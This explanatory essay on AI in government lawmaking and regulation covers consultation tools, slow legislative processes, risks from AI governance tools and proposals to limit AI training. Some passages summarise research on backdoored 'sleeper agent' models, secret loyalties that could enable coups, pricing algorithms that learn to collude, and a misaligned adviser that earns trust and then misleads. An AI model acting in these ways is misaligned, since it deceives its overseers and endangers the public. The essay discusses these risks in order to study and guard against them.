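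Consult then sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. If that is their total time, they had less than two seconds per response, so they can have read only a sample. The tool's F1 scores against two groups of human reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but this comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to agree.

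These are large savings on a task. The government also claims that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies. The water commission's call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, according to the ICO's *Independent Commission on the Water Sector Regulatory System* (2025). In July the government promised detailed proposals that autumn and a bill afterwards, and said Ofwat would stay in place in the meantime. Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms* records that the proposals were published on 20 January 2026. The House of Commons EFRA Committee was still waiting for the bill in November 2026, when it published *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting*.

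The UK government estimates that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year across 500 consultations, or 150 days per consultation. A team of ten would do that work in three weeks. The water review was much larger than average, so Consult might have saved a few months there, but by November 2026 Parliament had waited more than fifteen months for a bill since ministers announced the change.

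The Scottish case has a similar timeline. The consultation closed on 14 February 2025, and Makinson and colleagues published their evaluation five weeks later. The resulting bill became law almost fourteen months after the evaluation, on 12 May 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Bill queries* (2026). Some of the delay was useful because it gave ministers time to update their proposals after the consultation, which the Scottish Government describes in *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*.

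### The limit on faster drafting

An invented example shows why a huge gain on one task can have a modest effect on the whole process. Suppose a rule takes 24 months to make, with 9.6 months (40%) spent on analysis and drafting and 14.4 months on other steps. If AI does the analysis and drafting ten times faster, they take about one month and the rule takes 15.4 months. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the rule takes 14.5 months. The total can't fall below 14.4 months unless the other steps also get faster.

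Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the total time falls to

1 − p + p/s

of what it was. Saving 8.6 months is still valuable when AI is changing so fast. But the first tenfold speed-up achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and better models can then add less than a month.

The formula also helps to judge official promises. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write new laws and suggest amendments to existing ones, and forecast that this would make lawmaking 70% faster. If that means 70% less time, a tenfold speed-up in analysis and drafting would be enough only if those two steps now take up at least 78% of the total time. That share is more plausible in the Emirates, where the federal parliament is largely advisory, than in a country whose legislature can reject a bill.

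In 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. AI saved him some drafting, but the ordinance still needed the council's votes.

### Running an agency

Public agencies have the same difficulty when they apply rules. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of software that looked for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so. A better model would have found more fake firms, but it would not have given the department that procedure.

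US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Of the projects with a reported stage, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Agencies compile these lists themselves, and clearer instructions probably account for some of the growth. The lists also don't show whether anyone received a benefit payment or a licence sooner.

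Government budgeting is slower than AI development. Federal agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to ask for money without knowing what they will want to buy.

Building software inside the government doesn't remove this problem. British engineers made an assistant called Redbox, which summarised documents and drafted briefings for 5,330 officials at its peak. Technology companies then added similar tools to office software that departments already used, and the UK government stopped developing Redbox, though the engineers made the code public and used what they had learned in later projects.

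Albania tried to take the award of public contracts away from officials altogether. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, as a "minister" that would gradually take over these decisions, with the aim of removing corruption. The president's decree made Rama legally responsible for Diella. In December, prosecutors obtained house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, and for her deputy, on suspicion of rigging tenders. People still write the criteria and control the data for an automated tender, and automation may only make their influence harder to see.

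### Which delays are worth keeping?

AI can't shorten a vote by drafting the bill faster, so any further gain in the invented example has to come from the remaining 14.4 months. Suppose those months divide as follows.

| Step | Invented length | Purpose of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance by other departments | 4 months | Some checking for conflicts with other policies, but mostly waiting |
| Public consultation | 3 months | People learn of the proposal and prepare objections |
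| Queue for the legislature's attention | 3 months | None for this rule, though other bills use the time |
| Debate, amendment and votes | 2 months | Elected representatives consent or refuse |
| Preparation and legal challenge | 2.4 months | People get ready to comply, and courts can correct errors |

Halving the time spent on clearance and queuing would save 3.5 months and reduce the total time for the rule to 11.9 months. This is more than three times what would be saved by making the already accelerated drafting instantaneous. AI could help with part of this, for instance by checking a draft against existing laws, but departments also withhold clearance because they disagree. The queue exists because legislators have limited hours and other priorities, and a government that badly wants a bill can move it to the front without AI.

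Consultation is different because the wait gives people, such as a patients' group or a small business, time to hear about a proposal, discuss it and write a reply. Both the water review and the Scottish government kept their consultations open for eight weeks. If ministers cut the period to one week because AI could sort the answers overnight, they would hear mainly from organisations with lobbyists already at work. AI might justify a somewhat shorter period if it helped ordinary people understand a technical proposal quickly. It could also make consultation slower and less informative if people used it to send in ten times as many responses.

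Skipping these steps may not even save time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government saves three months by not consulting anyone, but this raises the chance of a successful court challenge from 10% to 40%. If losing in court delays the rule by a year, the expected delay from litigation grows by 3.6 months, which is more than the government saved. Rich companies bring some court cases to postpone rules they dislike, and a legislature could reasonably set deadlines for those cases. But the possibility of a challenge gives officials a reason to record their evidence and follow the law.

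People who lose a political argument are more likely to accept the result if they had a hearing and can vote the winners out. Rules depend partly on that acceptance, because few governments can enforce a law that most people resist. A government that wants to go faster therefore has to work out what each step in its process contributes, which is often disputed. The British environment department has suggested that it will need powers to amend primary legislation itself in order to reform water regulation quickly. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the EFRA Committee insists that any such powers be clearly and narrowly defined, though it also wants the new system in place by 2030.

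Legislatures can also take the time they need to debate AI controls before an emergency. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers, under which a new AI capability or a pattern of incidents automatically brings in stricter controls. Choosing the triggers is difficult because expert advice can change quickly. According to Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, AI safety researchers two or three years ago generally wanted developers to train models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. He says the emerging view is now the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade safeguards.

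### Designing institutions with AI

The calculation above assumes that governments keep their current procedures. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that institutions rest on unstated assumptions about what is hard and what is easy, and that technology changes both. Someone who wants to bake 1,000 cakes a day would build a factory, with different machines and different jobs, rather than buy 1,000 household ovens. Ball's main example is scientific research, but the argument applies to lawmaking too. If analysis takes little work, officials could prepare five versions of a rule and consult the public on them all at once, instead of preparing one and starting again when people object.

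AI could also help people test a rule before they adopt it. In the best-known experiment, the AI Economist, a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce simulated workers who gathered materials, traded and built houses while another AI system set their income taxes. Both the workers and the tax-setter learned by trial and error. By 2022 the team had found tax schedules that gave a better combination of equality and productivity than standard ones, at least in the simulation. Some simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Legislators would value this kind of warning because they often discover loopholes only after companies start using them.

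Simulated workers have only the motives that programmers give them, however, so success in a simulation is weak evidence about a country. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind tested an AI-designed rule on real people. Players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to put into a shared fund, and the rule determined how to divide the returns. The AI's rule won a majority of votes against the alternatives. But the researchers could learn what players liked by running the game many times, and no government can test a constitution that way.

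Simulation is a form of analysis, so it belongs to the 40% of the hypothetical process that AI can already speed up. Its main benefit would be fewer bad rules. If a quarter of rules failed and each failure took another 24 months to repair, halving the failure rate would save an average of three months per rule. Bullock and colleagues note that economists already use AI agents to test policy interventions in simulated markets. This work is still research, and a simulation would need a record of correct predictions before it was persuasive enough to replace a real pilot scheme.

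Using AI to search for agreements is at a similar stage. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) imagines legislative platforms that would pool information from many interested groups, look for compromises and flag contradictions between laws. The Habermas Machine did something like this for small groups of volunteers, but legislators also trade votes, protect their parties and think about the next election.

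vTaiwan, a platform on which Taiwanese citizens, officials and academics discuss proposed laws, uses the software Polis to find points of agreement. *From risk to revolution* (Krasodomski, 2023) describes how its discussions led to changes in the law on ride-hailing and on sharing intimate images without consent. Other governments praised the method but mostly did not adopt it. The software was available to them, so they must have lacked officials willing to let such a process influence their decisions.

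AI representation has had even less success. In the 2024 British general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI-run consultation with residents guide his votes in Parliament. He received 179 votes. More ambitious proposals would give each citizen an AI delegate to negotiate for them based on their views. Such a system could take account of far more detail than a vote every few years, but citizens would need a way to tell whether their delegate had represented them honestly, and someone to hold responsible if it hadn't.

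### Must governments adopt AI soon?

Writing for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob argues that governments cannot wait for such questions to be settled. She describes an "adoption gap" between the US government and private companies. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies further behind. She expects the gap to grow. Suppose an agency always gets AI systems a year after companies do. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, companies can automate eight-hour tasks when the agency can automate one-hour tasks. A year later, companies can automate 64-hour tasks and the agency can automate eight-hour tasks.

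A government in that position might be unable to check what AI companies tell it, or to respond fast enough to an attack carried out by software. Vaintrob also worries that it would eventually adopt AI in a panic after a crisis, with little time for testing and perhaps only one or two suppliers left. She prefers steps that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, repairing government data systems and fast-tracking purchases of products that another agency has already vetted. In case these steps fail, she wants teams of experts outside government who could join it in an emergency.

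Bullock and colleagues agree that a state can fall too far behind, but they think it can also become too strong. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state can enforce laws and society can restrain the state. If private groups have far better AI than the government, people may stop relying on the state to govern at all. If the government automates surveillance and the decisions that officials now make with some discretion, its rulers may be able to ignore everyone else. Faster adoption reduces the first danger but adds to the second, so Bullock and colleagues want human oversight and privacy protections built in from the start.

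The argument for governments adopting AI quickly is strongest where an agency has to examine AI itself. Inspectors without good tools and technical colleagues must rely on what a developer tells them about its models. The argument is weaker as a reason to expect governments to regulate frontier models. A government that does not want to restrict AI companies will not change its mind just because its analysts work faster, and it may become more reluctant once its own services depend on those companies' products. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed who did the work. Vaintrob herself lists dependence on AI among the things that could weaken oversight.

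Other writers see politics and bureaucracy as the obstacle. Xavier argues that the results of public-sector AI depend more on changes to routines, structures and culture than on the quality of the model. His article synthesises earlier research and adds no new data, but the tax department with no procedure for fake firms is a good example of his point. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots in US agencies told Brookings it had mattered a lot that a supervisor explicitly gave them freedom to experiment. Ball expects much fiercer resistance from people whose jobs and status depend on existing institutions, and thinks change becomes harder as societies grow richer and have more to lose.

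The evidence from water regulation, the Scottish bill and vTaiwan mostly supports this second view. AI might still weaken some political obstacles, for example by showing legislators a popular compromise. But it would have to change what politicians want to do, and using it to sort their correspondence faster doesn't show whether it can.

*A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* argues that the most useful thing to build is capable human institutions. Its author, Watney, expects the transition to advanced AI to involve many decisions under changing conditions, so governments need people with good judgement and the authority, money and technical staff to act on it. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, to be properly funded, which he estimates would take about $84 million a year. He also wants an independent investigator of AI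 accidents, modelled on the one for transport, and a reserve of engineers who could move quickly between AI companies and public service. AI could draft the charters for these bodies in an afternoon, but finding staff, getting them security clearances and earning the trust of both parties would take much longer. Watney thinks people are likely to be scarcer than money.

His plan also has a timing problem. As he points out, it took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and there may be much less time with AI. He hopes to compress a decade of trial and error into a few years by giving rival organisations the same mission, and by building some institutions outside government that governments could absorb later. Nobody knows whether that would work for AI. But governments can move fast when they have to. The United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet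 Union launching Sputnik, and Krasodomski describes how, during the Covid pandemic, Togo took ten days to build a digital system that paid cash to a quarter of its people.

Faster drafting becomes much more valuable in such moments. Suppose a crisis cuts the 14.4 months of political and administrative steps in the invented example to three. Analysis and drafting, at 9.6 months, would then take up most of the remaining time, and doing them ten times faster would cut the total from 12.6 months to about four. Officials could save that time only if they already had AI tools they had tested and knew how to check. Following Watney's advice to work out well-vetted policies before a crisis would save much of the same time without AI.

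## What harm could AI governance tools do?

AI governance tools could do harm even when they work well. A system that helps diplomats find a deal could also help companies fix prices, and officials who rely on an AI's good advice may lose the ability to recognize bad advice. Building the tools might also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

### Speeding up AI

A successful tool gives investors another reason to fund AI, and its developers may learn things that help people build stronger models. Both effects could make advanced AI arrive sooner. To judge whether this matters, Forethought proposes that developers compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if they didn't work on it and advanced AI came later.

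An automated negotiator is probably worth building, even though it might speed up AI development. Forethought argues that excitement about it could speed up AI by attracting investment, but that it would also slow AI by occupying talented people who might otherwise work on AI itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% and falls by 2 percentage points for every extra year people have to prepare. If the negotiator brings advanced AI forward by a day, it raises that risk by about 1 in 18,000. It is worth building if having it earlier lowers the risk by more than that, which it might do by preventing one serious crisis between rival AI powers.

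A tool that automates research has to do much more good to be worthwhile. If it brings advanced AI forward by two months, it adds a third of a percentage point to the risk. A tool that helped only with safety research could still be worthwhile if, for example, it cut the risk from 20% to 19%. The case for a general research assistant is weaker, because the companies building stronger models would use it too.

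Improving some governance tools could also speed up AI development, because the weak judgment that limits these tools also slows recursive self-improvement. For example, a method for training a model to predict which policies will work might also train it to predict which AI experiments will work. Tools built around existing models, such as software that summarises public consultations, carry much less of this risk.

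The result of Forethought's test also depends on how valuable delay is, which the test can't determine. Someone who thinks the world would waste an extra year will see almost no harm in speeding up AI and so will approve nearly every useful tool, while someone who expects safety research to advance quickly will reject more of them. Forethought adds that the balance may change, because the world loses more by going without AI applications as they do more of its important work.

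### Collusion and surveillance

Forethought, in its sketches of coordination tools, warns that confidential tools could help people set prices together, run crime rings or plot coups. A similar concern about prices has already arisen with RealPage, an American software company that recommended rents to landlords using data that included their competitors' private figures. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software helped landlords avoid competing, and RealPage later agreed to limits on its use of such data. Forethought's neutral mediator would also collect private information from several parties and suggest terms that suit them all. Those terms could still harm people outside the negotiation, such as tenants when landlords coordinate rents.

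The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *algorithmic price fixing* that exchanging information with competitors is usually not illegal in itself, though courts can treat it as evidence of price fixing. AI makes the exchanged information more complete and accurate, which makes it easier for competitors to move from sharing information to colluding.

AI systems can also learn to collude without anyone asking them to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Real markets are more complicated than this simulation, but a government that let AI delegates negotiate with companies' AI delegates would still have to watch for tacit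 agreements that no human had approved.

One reply is that better coordination should help large groups more than small ones. Five conspirators form only ten pairs of people who must agree, while 5,000 citizens form about 12.5 million. Small groups can already coordinate without AI, so large groups gain more when software reduces the effort each conversation takes.

Forethought describes software that would search people's messages and browsing history to match them with others who want the same things. Governments and companies could use that data for surveillance if many people can see it, but hiding it from everyone would let criminals find one another undetected. Forethought says it is not sure how best to handle this.

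Whoever runs a tool also learns what its users think. One tool designed by Forethought would privately interview up to 300 members of a group and map their disagreements. That map could help a company choose an office, but it could also help a ruler identify opponents.

### Coups with fewer people

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of informing on the others. The plot then has a 36% chance of staying secret. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 77%.

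In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might spread through the government as agencies adopted the models. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and attack while everyone else had weaker systems.

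This argument concerns future systems, and nobody has carried out such a coup. But part of the second route is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty that had to guide a model through months of plotting would be far more complicated, and perhaps easier to notice.

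Governance tools are relevant to all three routes. An agency that automates its work removes officials who might have refused an illegal order. A tool that helps a cabinet plan quickly also helps a single faction within it if the other factions don't have the tool.

Forethought offers three replies to worries about misuse. Coordination has very large benefits, including helping society organise against plotters. People will almost certainly develop these tools anyway, perhaps with less care. Some designs also have little potential for misuse, such as open facilitation, or widely available software that looks for loopholes in an organisation's rules.

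The first reply depends on who gets the tools. Forethought itself expects that expensive tools could favour wealthy users by default, while coordination across whole societies lags behind. The second reply is a reason to influence how the tools work, but it does little to justify making them arrive sooner. The third is the most convincing, though it covers only some of the programme. The list of safe designs omits confidential monitoring, which a treaty between AI powers might need most.

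### Promises that nobody can take back

Forethought warns that AI tools for making commitments could start a race to extort others, or lock in important choices before people are wise enough to make them. The tools also have a benefit. Negotiations often fail because the parties can't trust each other to keep a promise, and automated enforcement could solve that problem. Forethought sketches an AI arbitrator that would hear a dispute, explain its decision, and then release money held in escrow or impose a penalty.

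Extortion works better when the threat is automatic. Suppose one country demands 10 units of wealth from another and threatens an attack that would cost the victim 50 and the attacker 20. If the victim refuses, attacking would lose the attacker 20 and gain it nothing, so the victim has good reason to call the bluff. But if software will launch the attack after a refusal, whatever its owner then wants, the victim does better to pay 10 than to lose 50. The victim could protect itself by installing software that makes payment impossible, as long as it does so first and the other side knows. If both install their software in secret, the attack goes ahead and they lose 70 between them.

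Software can also enforce a treaty's mistakes. If it enforces a fixed limit on training computation, better algorithms will eventually let developers build the models the treaty was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit. Parties who benefit from the outdated limit might block any change.

In a small example from 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, and took currency worth about $50 million. The fund's code permitted the withdrawals. Most Ethereum users then switched to a new version of the blockchain that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old one. They could do this because the users together controlled the system. But rival governments might never agree to override an enforcement system that was hurting only one of them.

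The obvious remedy is to give people a way out of automatic enforcement. Forethought's arbitrator allows appeals, first to a more thorough automated review, then to human auditors for a larger fee, and finally to the courts. Treaties can expire or require regular renewal. But every way out makes the original commitment less credible, so designers can't remove the danger of automatic enforcement without losing some of its benefits. A reasonable compromise is to automate the monitoring, which gives everyone the same facts, and let people decide the penalties.

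### A very persuasive adviser

Governance tools talk to people, and the models behind them can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far between AI and skilled human persuaders, based on four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

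In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then spent about 14 minutes exchanging text messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

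The human persuaders had strong incentives. For instance, the best debaters could win £1,000, and every debater earned more for doing well relative to the AI. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
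| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool based on the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

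In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any of the bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and the canvassers increased it by less than 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner gave them false information.

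In a follow-up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

A single conversation with an AI is a poor way to change public opinion permanently, because its effect fades. Fading offers less protection when people act immediately. A minister who reads an AI briefing in the morning and signs an order at noon would be under its full effect, and the order would remain after the minister's opinion had drifted back. The opinion of an official who consults the same system every day might never drift back, but Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested repeated conversations.

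Officials may also be harder to persuade than volunteers in an online survey. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if it is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

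### When the adviser is wrong, or works for someone else

An AI adviser can be mistaken, biased or misaligned. Human advisers can be too, but a government can consult several who disagree. If every department uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

Replacing human advisers with copies of one AI model can make a group's majority decisions less reliable, even if the model is more accurate than each human. If nine human advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. If nine copies of a model that is right 90% of the time replace them, and every copy makes the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. In practice, human advisers also share mistakes, so the difference would be smaller.

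Bias may be hard to detect because it affects only a few answers. If an AI adviser gave biased answers only to the one question in a thousand where its supplier had a lot at stake, an auditor who checked 300 random answers would have a 74% chance of seeing no biased ones. A misaligned system could similarly earn its users' trust on ordinary questions and then mislead them on an important one.

The danger is greatest when a tool's supplier is also the company being regulated. For example, a regulator might use an AI company's model to decide whether that company's next model is safe to release. The company could influence the decision without making its model lie, by training it to be especially cautious about recommending new rules. It might sincerely believe this made the model more neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their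 models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

A regulator that depends on an AI company's tools can threaten that company less credibly. If a safety agency ordered the company to switch off a dangerous model, the agency's own analysts might lose their main tool. They could also lose it if the company raised prices or withdrew the service during a dispute.

Lobbyists already give governments self-interested advice, and in one respect an AI adviser is easier to check. An agency can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only the name of the company or industry, and see whether the answer changes. The test is useful only if officials then use the version the agency tested. A later change to the AI's instructions can alter the advice in every department that uses it at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing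 up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

### States that no longer need people

Even honest, accurate and well-controlled tools might slowly reduce people's influence over their governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions respond to people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them to work, pay taxes and fight. This need is easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people in this way.

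In their account of the state, people's usefulness gives them power at several points:

- Governments that live on taxes from workers have a reason to educate those workers and keep them productive. If most revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken.
- Rulers need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and who have families among the public. Automated forces would do neither.
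- Officials and judges apply laws with some discretion. Software could apply them more consistently, but the law might become too complicated for anyone to understand without more software.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They also think attempts to protect one part of society can weaken another. For example, if AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them with payments, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. All of this can happen without any AI system rebelling, as long as companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

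AI governance tools could reduce people's influence over government, and the early stages might look like success. Crime could fall and public services could improve while elections continued but mattered less. Trials of these tools usually measure speed, cost, accuracy or satisfaction, all of which could improve as people lost influence.

The historical evidence only partly supports the argument. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and did not find that dependence on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that oil states still need human soldiers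 and officials, and that pensioners live among workers whom the state can't ignore. No state has yet been able to function with hardly any people, so the argument has not been tested directly.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or an unpopular automated police force might cause a revolt, or at least a change of government, while people still have enough power to bring one about. For the gradual loss of power to continue, it must be slow enough that people never resist effectively.

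Kulveit and colleagues support some governance tools, and their own remedies include forecasting, better collective bargaining, faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests. By their argument, a tool helps citizens if it gives them more influence and harms them if it makes the state need them less. AI delegates could do both, because they could let a busy nurse take part in a hundred consultations a year but also let a government hold those consultations without speaking to a nurse.

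### Which safeguards work?

Limiting how fast and how much an AI system writes is one of the few safeguards with direct experimental support. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, these limits cut the AI's effect on opinion by 4.2 points, but participants also felt they had learned less. An agency that adopted them would therefore lose some of the benefit of a well-informed adviser. Other protections did worse. Coaching led the debaters to write more and use more facts, but did not make them significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-written does not make them less persuasive.

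Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team failed, but it could only question the model and could not examine its internal workings or training data. A government that buys AI as an ordinary online service has roughly the fourth team's access, so it would need to negotiate for more before relying on such audits.

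*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) suggests tackling collusion between AI agents by adapting methods that already work on people, including penalties, audits, market rules and leniency for whoever reports the others. Nobody yet knows how well these methods would work on AI agents. It can be hard to tell which agent started the collusion, and an operator can copy or modify an agent that has a bad record. Investigators would also have to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. If two AI companies secretly agreed to delay their next models, the messages between their negotiating systems could look much the same whether the companies were protecting the public or their profits.

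Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems loyal to individuals, audits for secret loyalties, and access to powerful AI for several independent bodies instead of one leader's staff. Using models from different suppliers would also help, but only if the models fail on different questions. Companies often train on similar data, so an agency should measure how often the models make the same error before counting them as separate opinions.

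Most proposals also keep a person in charge of important decisions, but that person needs the time and knowledge to disagree. When Scottish officials checked how the Consult tool had sorted public responses, the median check took 23 seconds, which may be enough for a list of themes but not for a benefit claim or an arrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly temporary, because the more value companies and countries give up by keeping to a limit, the more reason they have to get around it. They suggest tracking warning signs such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They do not know what levels of these signs would mean that people had lost too much influence to recover it, and they write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping that loss.

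## How could AI development be slowed, and would the limits hold?

Slowing AI development requires limiting something that outsiders can measure. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. People care about the danger itself, but experts disagree widely about it. The main proposals make different compromises between limiting computing power and limiting danger directly.

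| Instrument | What it limits | Who would enforce it | How they would check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Computation per training run, and some AI research | A coalition led by the US and China | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers | Hidden chips, better algorithms, countries that refuse to join |
| Hardwired pause | The kind of chip people may own | Governments, especially those with chip factories | Counting old chips as owners hand them in | Hidden chips, or factories that go back to the old design |
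| Temporary US pause | All improvement of frontier models | The US government | Confirming that companies' chips only serve customers | Weak legal authority, foreign rivals |
| Compute shares | Computing power for improving models | The US government, through auditors | Auditors inside the companies | Better algorithms that need little computing power |
| Age limit on research models | Use of new models in AI research | The US government | Records of which models researchers use | Disputes over what counts as research |
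| Risk ceiling | The estimated risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors and the US government | Judging each company's evidence of safety | Mistaken or pliable assessors |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | A US agency | Evaluators inside the companies | Many small upgrades instead of one large one |
| Capability limits | How far AI may exceed people | Not specified | Tests of how well a model predicts text | Companies that measure themselves |

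### A worldwide limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out the most detailed plan for a worldwide halt. The draft agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely.

Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not legally repeat even that run. People could keep using existing models.

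To enforce this, the coalition would have to locate the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could break the lower limit of 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to break the upper limit of 10²⁴.

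Inspectors would then check whether a data centre is training new models or only running existing ones (inference). A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas a few chips can answer a user's question. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips could do some of the checking.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them about their work. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done banned research. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could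 continue.

The political will for this agreement does not exist, as Scher and colleagues admit. They suggest adopting it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full limits, as arms-control negotiators have often done. But the early stages would not stop anyone from training larger models. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and under a staged approach someone could train one before the full limits apply.

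Leaving the chips in place also makes it easier to abandon the agreement. A country that openly withdrew could restart training almost at once, and the others would have little time to respond.

### Replacing the chips

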